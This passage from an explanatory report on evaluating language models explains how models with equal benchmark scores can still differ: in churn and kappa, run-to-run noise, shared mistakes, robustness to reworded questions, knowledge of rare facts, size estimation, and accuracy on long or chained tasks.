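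Cohen's kappa compares this overlap with what chance would produce. The observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, which is 1 minus the churn. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the share expected if the two models' successes were unrelated. For two models with 70% accuracy, *p*ₑ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), so with churn of 20% it is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. This means the models' agreement exceeds chance by about half the maximum possible amount.

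| Items both models get right, out of 100 | Churn | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 20% | 0.52 |
| 49 | 42% | 0.00 |
| 40 | 60% | −0.43 |

Kappa is useful because the same churn means different things at different levels of accuracy. For two models with 70% accuracy, churn of 10% gives a kappa of 0.76, which is close agreement. For two models with 95% accuracy, 10% is the highest possible churn. It occurs when they never get the same question wrong, and it gives a kappa slightly below zero.

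A high kappa isn't evidence that one model copied the other. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every question as equally hard, but benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Two students who have never met will both tend to pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, which alone puts their kappa above zero.

Churn and kappa don't distinguish between different wrong answers. Answer disagreement, the share of items on which two models give different answers, also counts items that both got wrong in different ways, so it is never lower than churn. A measure by Goel and colleagues (2025) also corrects for accuracy. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), it counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that each model gave to the answer choices. That makes it more informative than kappa, but an evaluator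 can use it in full only when those probabilities are available.

Churn is enough if all wrong answers are equally bad, but answer disagreement is the better count if someone will act on the answers. When a model sorts customers' complaints into departments, for example, two different mistakes send a complaint to different departments.

### Compressed copies and rival models

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public item-level results, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median difference in score was 2.2 points, and the median churn was 12%. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they differed on which items they got right.

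The most extreme of those ties was on 198 geography questions from MMLU. The compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and another 34 right that the original had got wrong. Accuracy was therefore unchanged, even though the marks had changed on about a third of the questions. Ties like this are more likely to happen by chance on a small set, and many of the sets were small. The median churn among all 145 ties was 7.2%.

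Most of these comparisons involve models from 2023 that volunteers had compressed, and the rest involve a single vendor's more recent releases, so they don't represent compressed models in general. Median churn was 13.7% in the older group and 4.8% in the newer one. The typical difference in total score was smaller in the newer group by about the same factor, so churn was roughly five times as large as the score difference in both groups.

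Two compressed copies of one model can also differ from each other. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested the copies on 1,000 GSM8K problems. GPTQ scored 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, averaged over five versions of each. Only the GPTQ copy was right on 9.1% of the problems and only the AWQ copy on 8.5%, so churn was 17.7%. Answer disagreement was higher, at 28.7%, because on another 11% of the problems both copies were wrong but gave different answers.

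The five versions differed only in the sample of text that the methods used to decide how to round the model's parameters. Singh repeated the experiment with four models and two benchmarks, and in five of the eight combinations, which method did better depended on the sample. If a developer had compressed the model once with each method, the choice between them could have depended largely on luck.

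Yang and Wang also measured answer disagreement, but between different models rather than copies of one. Among models with accuracy above 60%, pairs gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, and between 17% and 32% on GPQA. These figures can't be compared directly with Singh's median churn of 12%, so they don't show that rival models differ two or three times as much as compressed copies. Disagreement includes questions that both models get wrong with different answers, while churn counts only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If two models each have 70% accuracy and give different answers to 38% of the questions, churn could be anything from 16% to 38%, depending on how often they give the same wrong answer.

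Answer disagreement alone doesn't support Yang and Wang's remark that models with equal accuracy differ in which seven out of ten questions they get right. Two models could solve the same seven and give different wrong answers to the other three. The remark is probably true of most of their model pairs, but only churn directly measures whether two models get different questions right.

### Telling differences from noise

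Yang and Wang argue that the disagreement on these benchmarks can't be random noise, because the prompts were fixed and the models ran with deterministic decoding. The temperature was zero, so the models took the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A language model does a vast number of such additions for every token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens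 have almost the same probability, a tiny change in rounding can change which one ranks first. The response then continues from a different token and may reach a different answer.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's results vary between runs. They ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with the temperature at zero and everything else unchanged. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15% between the best run and the worst. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of the questions in a set of logic puzzles about the order of three objects, but to only half of the college mathematics questions.

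If only one of ten runs gives a different answer to a question, 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree on it, or a fifth, and more disagree if the answers vary more. Two runs of GPT-4o on college mathematics would therefore disagree on at least a tenth of the questions on average, even though the model is the same. As a rough comparison, the lowest disagreement that Yang and Wang report between two top models on MMLU-Pro is 16%.

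The college mathematics figure is a bad case and comes from 100 questions. Atil and colleagues also warn that their program for extracting answers relied on many hand-written rules, so some of the variation might look different with another program. But they found that longer responses were less stable, which suggests the problem could also affect models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a small reasoning model that took a mathematics competition test under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, always at temperature zero. The standard deviation of its accuracy was as high as 9% with the usual 16-bit numbers and almost zero with more precise 32-bit numbers.

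Fixed decoding therefore doesn't rule out noise, at least for the benchmark results, which Yang and Wang took from other organisations' records. Noise could explain much of the disagreement between the most similar pairs. It is much less likely to explain disagreement as high as 38%, given how stable the models were on most of the easier tasks. The same doubt applies to the compression study, because each comparison involved two separate runs, and some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to compression.

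An evaluator can estimate how much of the disagreement between two models is noise by running each model twice under the same conditions. Suppose model A's answers change between runs on 6% of the items, model B's change on 8%, and the two models' answers differ from each other on 25%. Most of the disagreement is then a real difference between the models. If their answers differ on only 9%, noise may account for most of it. Running an open model on one's own computer can remove the noise altogether. Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B this way, without the usual techniques for speeding it up, and got the same results every time.

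### When disagreements change a result

Twenty per cent churn may be harmless if the differences fall at random. Yang and Wang illustrate the alternative with an imaginary trial of a new antibiotic, in which a model reads patients' notes and records who had a side effect. They set the true effect of the drug on side effects at 1.0 and simulated three annotators:

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
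|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mostly in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mostly in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators have almost the same score, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Both misjudge the drug's safety by more than the annotator that makes over twice as many mistakes. An evaluator who knew only the accuracies would have chosen one of these two.

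Yang and Wang found a similar but less extreme result in real data. They used a trial of a reading programme for 5,494 American first- and second-grade pupils, in which trained people had scored the children's essays. They had eight language models score the same essays and repeated the original analysis with each set of scores. All eight analyses showed that the programme helped. The estimated effect ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, compared with 0.44 for the human scorers.

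A model's overall agreement with human scores was a poor guide to its estimate of the programme's effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, but its estimated effect was rather modest. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human estimate, with a correlation of 0.65. A model can rank most essays sensibly and still mark the pupils in the programme slightly too low, which is enough to shrink the estimated effect.

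In another case, the choice of model reversed the conclusion. A study had found that Russian state television linked Russian officials with good economic news more often than with bad. When the eight models classified the news items, some reproduced this finding, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite result. Gemma disagreed with gpt-oss-120B, which reproduced the finding, on half of the items. Noise is less likely to explain these differences than those on the benchmarks, because Yang and Wang ran these models themselves on one type of hardware and followed the software's instructions for reproducible results.

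Both cases show that a researcher can't assume two capable models will lead to the same finding, but neither isolates the differences between models with equal scores. Gemma-3-27B has nearly four times as many parameters as Olmo-3-7B, so part of the range in the reading trial may reflect a difference in ability. Attributing economic news to officials takes interpretation, and people also disagree about it. Repeating the analysis with a second model takes little work compared with running the original study, and checking some of the labels by hand can show whether a model makes more mistakes for one group than another.

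### Shared mistakes

So far the evidence has been about how models differ, but their mistakes also coincide far more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. Their largest sets of results were these:

| Source of the results | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | If wrong choices were random |
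|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a collection of tests run at Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| A public ranking by the model-hosting site Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made mistakes that were more alike, as did open models with the same basic design or a similar size. Mistakes were also more alike among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies and after Kim and colleagues allowed for the other factors. On this evidence, a buyer who picks two leading models to check each other will catch fewer errors than expected.

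Random choice is a low standard, though. Multiple-choice tests include wrong answers that look right, and people who don't know the answer tend to pick the same one. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be scored as making the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of a very accurate model's errors, which could partly explain why accurate models look more alike. Comparing the models with a group of human experts would help separate these explanations from a similarity specific to language models.

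Two models can share many mistakes and still disagree often. Suppose each gets 70 of 100 questions right, with 60 of those in common. Churn is then 20%, and both models get the same 20 questions wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer to 60% of these, as on HELM, they agree on 12 and differ on 8. Answer disagreement is therefore 28%, near the middle of the range that Yang and Wang found among top models, even though the two models are much more alike than they would be by chance.

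Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Up to 20 firms each used a language model to rank the same CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure unfair rejections. But it suggests that an applicant turned down by one firm's model can't expect an independent assessment from another's.

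### Breaking the score down by subject

After finding the items on which two models differ, the evaluator checks whether those items have something in common. The simplest way is to sort them by subject. Of two models that both score 70% overall, one may be ten points better in law and the other ten points better in physics. Knowing this is far more useful to a law firm than knowing that the totals are equal.

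*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a number called HARMONY, which indicates whether a benchmark's total is a fair summary of its parts. For a given model, the method divides the items into groups and measures accuracy in each. Each group gets a weight that grows with its size and falls sharply as its accuracy moves away from the overall average. HARMONY is the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means many groups carry similar weight, while a low value means a few groups dominate, either because they contain most of the items or because the model's accuracy in the others is far from the average.

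The method groups two items if the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible answers on both, so the groups usually don't match school subjects and can differ from one model to the next. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did this for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences in HARMONY between benchmarks. They then removed items that were too similar to others, taking more from the benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but often shifted by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. A model's overall score on PubMedQA therefore depends a good deal on how many questions of each kind its makers happened to include.

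HARMONY is less suitable for comparing two models than its description suggests. On a benchmark with four groups of equal size, a model with 70% accuracy in every group has a HARMONY of 1. A model with 90% in two groups and 50% in the other two also has a HARMONY of 1, because every group is equally far from the average of 70% and so gets the same weight. A model with 75% in three groups and 55% in the fourth has a HARMONY of about 0.79, although its accuracy varies less across groups than the second model's. HARMONY can help reveal that a total score leaves something out, but a high value doesn't show that a model is equally good at everything.

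A simple table of accuracy by subject avoids this problem, as long as the questions are grouped the same way for both models. The groups can be the subjects assigned by the benchmark's makers, or they can be based on the wording of the questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found much the same pattern across benchmarks when they grouped questions by wording, which also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

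Real differences between models are hard to tell from chance when a subject has few questions. With 100 questions and churn of 20%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so a gap of less than nine points could easily be chance. An evaluator who tests each of MMLU's 57 subjects at the 5% level should expect about three significant differences even between models that are equally good at everything. Evaluators can reduce this risk by looking for differences in one half of the items and checking them on the other half, or by naming the subjects that matter before looking at the results.

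## Comparing large and small models outside the benchmark's own questions

Small models now match the benchmark scores of much larger ones from a few years ago. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters that scores as well on MMLU as a 2023 model with 70 billion. The larger model usually costs more to run, so someone choosing between two such models wants to know whether it is better at anything the benchmark leaves out. Some users are sure that it is, and call the quality they miss in smaller models "big model smell". Evaluators can check by rewording the benchmark's questions, asking about rarer facts, chaining questions together or making tasks longer. Each of these changes can separate models with the same score, but only some favour the larger model.

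### Whether size matters when the loss is equal

Researchers disagree about whether size matters when two models predict text equally well. They measure how well a model predicts text by its pre-training loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Better predictions mean a lower loss, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. A developer can often bring a small model to the same loss as a larger one by training it on more text.

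In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same collection of text, with the same basic design and the same way of dividing text into tokens. Models with equal loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size and however much text they had seen. If this holds generally, a larger model is better only because it reaches a lower loss.

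Liu and colleagues, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), had found the opposite. Their larger models did better on later tasks than smaller models with the same loss. So did models they kept training after the loss had stopped falling. They explain this as a form of underspecification, in which many settings of the parameters give the same loss, and ordinary training tends towards those that also work well on other tasks.

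Both findings could be right under different conditions. Liu and colleagues used simplified datasets and saw the differences mainly when the loss was close to its lowest possible value. Once the loss reaches that value, a model can improve without the loss changing. Du and colleagues trained their models on ordinary text, and those models were probably much further from that limit.

Neither finding is enough to choose between two commercial models, because companies rarely publish their models' losses, and losses can't be compared directly when the models divide text into tokens differently. An equal benchmark score is much weaker evidence than an equal loss that two models will perform similarly on other work. Either distillation or training on problems like those in the benchmark can raise a small model's score without making it much better at predicting text in general. So even if Du and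 colleagues are right, the larger of two models with the same score may have the lower loss and do better on other work.

### Rewording the questions

A benchmark includes only one wording of each question, but users phrase the same request in many ways. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly under a random wording with the same meaning. An evaluator estimates this by testing the model on several wordings, so a model that answers six of eight correctly has an estimated accessibility of 0.75.

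The accessibility profile is the full set of these values for one model on one benchmark. Its average is the chance of success on a random question in a random wording. Faghih and colleagues derive two other measures from it. Access@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question succeeds when each attempt uses a new random wording. Reliable@k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. For a question with accessibility *A*, the formulas are:

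Access@k = 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*

Reliable@k = *A*^*k*

The evaluator averages each of these over all the questions. Suppose that a steady model always gets 70 of 100 questions right and never gets the other 30 right. A patchy model always gets 40 right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 60. Both average 70%, but they come out very differently on the two measures:

| Measure | Steady model | Patchy model |
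|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility | 70% | 70% |
| Access@2 | 70% | 85% |
| Reliable@2 | 70% | 55% |
| Access@5 | 70% | 98% |
| Reliable@5 | 70% | 42% |

The patchy model suits a programmer whose tests catch faulty code, because the programmer can keep asking until the code works. A company that feeds the answers into another program without checking them is better off with the steady model.

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from six benchmarks, for example by reordering clauses or making the tone casual or polite. They discarded near copies and had two other models check that the remaining versions meant the same as the original. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on about 97% of the pairs they examined. More than twenty models, many of them small, then answered each question in at least five wordings.

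On MMLU, the typical model got 71% of questions right in their original wording, but only 46% right under every tested wording (its reliable share). It got 37% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others.

Across five of the benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by two points or less. In 53% of these pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Equal averages make such reversals likely, so this result is less striking than it sounds. For example, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average, as in the table above, so if two models have exactly the same average, a lead on one of these measures comes with an equal deficit on the other.

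The gaps on Reliable@5 and Access@5 both exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and in 8 of those both were statistically significant. The largest reversal was on MMLU, between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

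Some of the variation between wordings is random. To estimate how much, Faghih and colleagues had four models answer questions in seven wordings, five times each, with tokens chosen partly at random. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Wording mattered more than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A test that repeats one wording five times will therefore usually overstate how dependable a model is for people who phrase their requests differently.

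### Size and robustness

To see what happens as models grow, Faghih and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes within three model families: Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1. These are the average results for the smaller and larger model in each step:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, smaller to larger | Reliable share, smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.0% to 94.6% | 67.7% to 81.0% |
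| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 82.5% to 90.7% | 64.8% to 77.3% |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 69.7% to 76.3% | 50.5% to 60.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.2% to 75.3% | 47.0% to 56.1% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 41.7% to 50.9% | 15.5% to 22.5% |

The reliable share rose more than accuracy did on four of the five benchmarks, and twice as much on GSM8K. But the larger models were also more accurate, so these results don't show that a large model is more reliable than a small one with the same accuracy. Anything that raised accuracy might have had a similar effect.

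Turning a model's reasoning mode on or off can matter more than changing its size. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU fell by 7.1 points and its reliable share fell by 23.2 points.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, report a comparison closer to the one a buyer needs. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 variants that included paraphrases, stray characters, different worked examples in the prompt and different temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer in all 24, even if that answer was wrong. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading test, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within one point of each other, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. A 22-point gap on 100 questions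 is unlikely to be chance, although Ashury-Tahan and colleagues present this pair as an exception.

Their main finding is that models with similar scores are usually similarly robust. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the score explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. They also looked at results from an earlier collection of tests on reading tables. On one of these, a set of questions about financial reports, Llama 3.1 performed about the same with 405 billion parameters as with 70 billion, scoring 36% and 37% respectively, with a robustness of 49% in both cases.

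The 92.4% figure is less relevant to tied models than it seems, because the datasets range from very easy to very hard. Models are more robust on easy datasets, and that alone produces a strong relationship between score and robustness. On the easiest dataset, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, every model scored between 95% and 97%, but robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. Some of that range could be chance, again because there were only 100 questions.

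Faghih and colleagues also found that ranking the models by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by reliable share. But in 24% of the 164 pairs whose accuracy was within three points, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share. Benchmark scores are therefore a good guide to which of two models is more robust only when the scores are far apart.

A test of this kind needn't require more answers than an ordinary benchmark run, since asking half the questions in two wordings takes as many answers as asking all of them in one. On the four larger benchmarks, two wordings of half the questions were enough to estimate average accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within five points at least 95% of the time for every model.

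### Asking about rarer facts

Questions about rare facts separate large models from small ones more consistently than reworded questions do. A model can solve a new arithmetic problem by applying general rules, but no rule gives the year in which a small museum opened. The model has to store that year in its parameters, which can hold between about 2 and 3.6 bits each, according to experiments Li cites. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such years, even if it stored nothing else.

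Models without the capacity to store every fact tend to lose the rarest ones. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review several reasons for this. Each time a fact appears in the training text, the parameters move slightly towards it. Rare facts get only a few of these adjustments, and later training on other subjects can undo them. Models with little capacity also tend to learn general rules at the expense of individual facts. Larger models retain facts that appear less often.

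Better training methods improve skills much more than knowledge of rare facts. Li cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months. This would explain how new small models catch up with old large ones on reasoning benchmarks. But among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no clear sign that newer models know more rare facts than older models of the same size. If a small new model and a large old one have the same score on a reasoning benchmark, the large one will probably know more rare facts.

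Li's test contains 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest tier includes computer scientists whose work has 10 to 50 citations. For each one, the model has to name the researcher's field and give one correct detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't do this reliably.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception to the advantage of size. A model with 4 billion parameters that its developer had tuned for Taiwan scored 46.2% on questions about everyday life there, close to the 46.9% scored by Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion. But the small model scored 20 points lower than Llama 3.3 on Taiwan's professional examinations. Extra training on one subject can evidently make up for much of the difference in size on that subject, but it doesn't give a small model the breadth of a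 large one.

Llama 3.3 and the small model tied on everyday questions partly because of how Huang and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of seven models got it wrong, and Llama was one of the seven. Their figures imply that 191 of the 1,696 questions are in the test only because Llama failed them. On the other 1,505, Llama scored 52.9%. The small model wasn't among the seven, so the selection didn't lower its score in the same way. On a neutral set of questions, the small model would probably have scored several points below Llama.

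### Estimating the size of a closed model

Knowledge of rare facts depends so much on a model's size that an evaluator can use it to estimate the size when the developer keeps it secret. Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of points. The line accounted for 91% of the variation. Li uses the same line to estimate a closed model's parameter count from its score.

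The estimates are rough. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% interval for a new model extends about a factor of three either way, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters is compatible with anything from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. If the errors for two models are independent, their estimates would have to differ almost fivefold for an evaluator to say with similar confidence which model is larger. A model that declines to answer obscure questions will also seem smaller than it is.

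Many current models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into separate groups and use only a few groups for each token. Their total size counts all the parameters, while their active size counts only those used for each token. For these models, Li found that total size explained 67% of the variation in knowledge and active size explained 41%. This makes sense because a fact can be stored in parameters that most tokens never use.

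*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from memorised text instead of facts. The method gives a model fragments of popular texts and checks whether it predicts the next token, which larger models do more often. This gives a cautious lower limit on each model's size and a statistical test of which of two models is larger. The test is more useful for comparing two models with the same benchmark score, since that doesn't require knowing either size exactly.

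When Nikolić applied the method to well-known closed models, the results ranked each company's models in the same order as its product range. They also suggested that some developers had made their models much larger from one generation to the next, while others had kept theirs below a certain size. The matching order is encouraging, but it can't confirm the models' actual sizes, which remain secret.

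### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model may have stored a rare fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text that came just before the fact and having it complete the statement or answer a question about it. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without that text, two of them in reverse. For example, it had to say where Oasis played its first concert and which band played its first concert at that venue.

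By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them when answering immediately. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Making a model larger increased the number of facts it stored but didn't necessarily improve its recall.

These results are compatible with Li's, because a fact in Wikipedia is probably much better represented in the training text than the work of a little-known researcher. The leading models may store nearly all the facts in the Wikipedia test and still lack the capacity for many rarer ones. But a small model that recalls well can match a larger one that recalls badly, so it's worth asking both models about the same fact in more than one way, with reasoning turned on.

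Reasoning can't recover a fact the model never stored. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model tuned for Taiwan. On the everyday questions, the reasoning version scored 39.0% and the ordinary version scored 40.9%.

### Knowledge in current models

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) provides more recent evidence that size matters for specialist knowledge. It tested 12 current models on 321 questions from Japanese accounting, tax, banking and financial planning exams held between May and August 2026. For the nine open models, the correlation between total parameters and score was 0.82. Missing or incorrect knowledge was the most common reason for failure in most models, while calculation errors were rare.

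Size still left much of the variation unexplained. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.1%, while three models with about twice as many parameters (Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4) scored between 58% and 62%. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both have 2.8 trillion parameters, but K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher after further post-training.

Access to the web made stored knowledge less important. The best open model was 12.4 points behind the best closed model without tools and 4.4 points behind with them. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, perhaps because stored knowledge of a subject helps a model choose what to look up.

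Tools also separated two nearly tied models. Without tools, Kimi K2.6 scored 59.1% and GLM 5.3 Flash 57.7%. With web access and a command line, Kimi reached 74.7% and GLM 87.6%, each using its best scaffold. A comparison of models that will be used with a search tool should therefore include that tool.

### Chaining two questions

Two models that do equally well on single questions may differ when one answer depends on another. Hosseini and colleagues tested this in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) by joining pairs of GSM8K problems. For example, the first problem might ask how many rolls a baker makes if she fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. The second would call that number X and ask how much X rolls bring in at $2 each. The model has to get both answers right.

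If a model's chance of solving one problem doesn't depend on whether it has just solved another, its expected score on pairs of problems is the product of its accuracies on the two separately. A model with 90% accuracy on each problem should solve about 81% of the pairs. If it solves only 65%, combining the problems has caused difficulties that neither causes alone.

Most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested scored below the expected figure, and the shortfall was larger in small, cheap and mathematics-specialised models. Models with the same benchmark score can differ in this way, since the expected figure already allows for each model's accuracy on single problems. Hosseini and colleagues found that the models were distracted by the extra text and reasoned poorly on the later problem. They did not think that leaked test questions explained the shortfall. Further training on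 GSM8K could make a model fit that benchmark too closely.

These results are for models from 2024. Newer models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, which lets them finish one problem before starting the next, so the shortfall may now be much smaller. Small models have also become very good at single GSM8K problems. The typical model tested by Faghih and colleagues scored 93.8%. A repeat of the experiment should probably use harder questions, or two linked steps from real work, such as finding the total on an invoice and then calculating the tax.

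### Lengthening the task

A longer task can magnify a difference too small for a benchmark to detect. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that every step has to be right, and that a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is *p* to the power *n*. The length at which that chance falls to one half is:

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

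A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. A model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. On a benchmark of 200 single steps, the two would average about 2 and 0.2 mistakes, so their scores would look almost equal. On a task of 200 steps, the first would succeed about 13% of the time and the second about 82%.

Sinha and colleagues used this reasoning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. They then measured how far real models depart from the formula. To test how well models carry out a plan, they designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received words from the list, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

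Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. This is some of the most direct evidence that size can matter when short-test scores are equal. But the formula alone might explain part of the difference, because "almost perfect" can mean 99% or 99.9% accuracy on each turn.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes that *p* stays the same. Long conversations are harder to keep track of, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy also fell because models were more likely to make a mistake when the conversation already contained their own earlier mistakes. They showed this by changing the number of errors in the record of previous turns. Larger size alone didn't remove the effect, but letting the model reason before each answer greatly reduced it. Reasoning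 also allowed models to complete many more steps within a single turn.

Models can also do better on real tasks than the formula implies. In the running total, one uncorrected mistake makes every later total wrong. A model writing software can run its program and fix any failures, so a mistake at one step needn't ruin the result. A model that is less accurate per step but checks its work more reliably could therefore finish more tasks than a more accurate one. To learn whether the larger of two models is worth its price for long work, an evaluator needs to test both on tasks of realistic length, with the same opportunities to check and correct their work.

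### Two gpt-oss models on financial regulation

The gpt-oss models that differed so much in robustness on BoolQ scored almost the same on a test of Indian financial regulation. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave twelve models 406 questions about passages from official rules. The version with about 120 billion parameters scored 77.1%, and the one with about 20 billion scored 76.8%. Their mistakes also overlapped more than those of any other pair. Both models missed 42.7% of the questions that at least one of them missed, compared with a median of 27.4% across all 66 pairs. Pall concludes that the extra parameters did not help with whatever limits these models on the test.

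The published figures imply that both models got about 56 of the same questions wrong, and that one model or the other, but not both, missed about 75 more. Churn was therefore about 18%, which is higher than is typical between a compressed model and its original. Cohen's kappa comes to about 0.48, so the models agreed well beyond chance, but the sets of questions they answered correctly still differed noticeably.

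Many of the shared mistakes may also have come from how the answers were formatted rather than from misunderstanding the rules. The scoring program compared each response with a reference answer and could reject a correct response in an unexpected form. A small language model from Microsoft judged most of the answers again, and for each gpt-oss model it accepted about 92% of those that the program had marked wrong. This judge also made mistakes, and when it disagreed with another model judge, Pall's own reading supported it only 43% of the time. Even so, much of the overlap is probably there because the two models come from the same company and format their answers in similar ways.

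The models' design may also explain the tie. Both are mixtures of experts, and their active parameter counts are much closer than their names suggest, about 5.1 billion for the larger and 3.6 billion for the smaller. The larger model's main advantage is that it can store more facts, but Pall supplied the relevant passage with every question, so the models had little need for them. Questions about Indian regulation asked without the passages would test that advantage better.

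Pall also points to a tie between Llama 4 Scout (83.3%) and Llama 3.3 (83.7%), and treats Llama 3.3 as four times larger. But that comparison counts only Scout's 17 billion active parameters. Scout has about 109 billion parameters in total, more than Llama 3.3's 70 billion.

For a buyer who will always supply the relevant documents, Pall's result is a reason to try the smaller gpt-oss model first. But Pall asked each question in only one wording, so the tie doesn't rule out a difference in robustness like the one on BoolQ. The buyer could check by rewording a sample of their own questions and running both models on them.

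## Finding differences in free text

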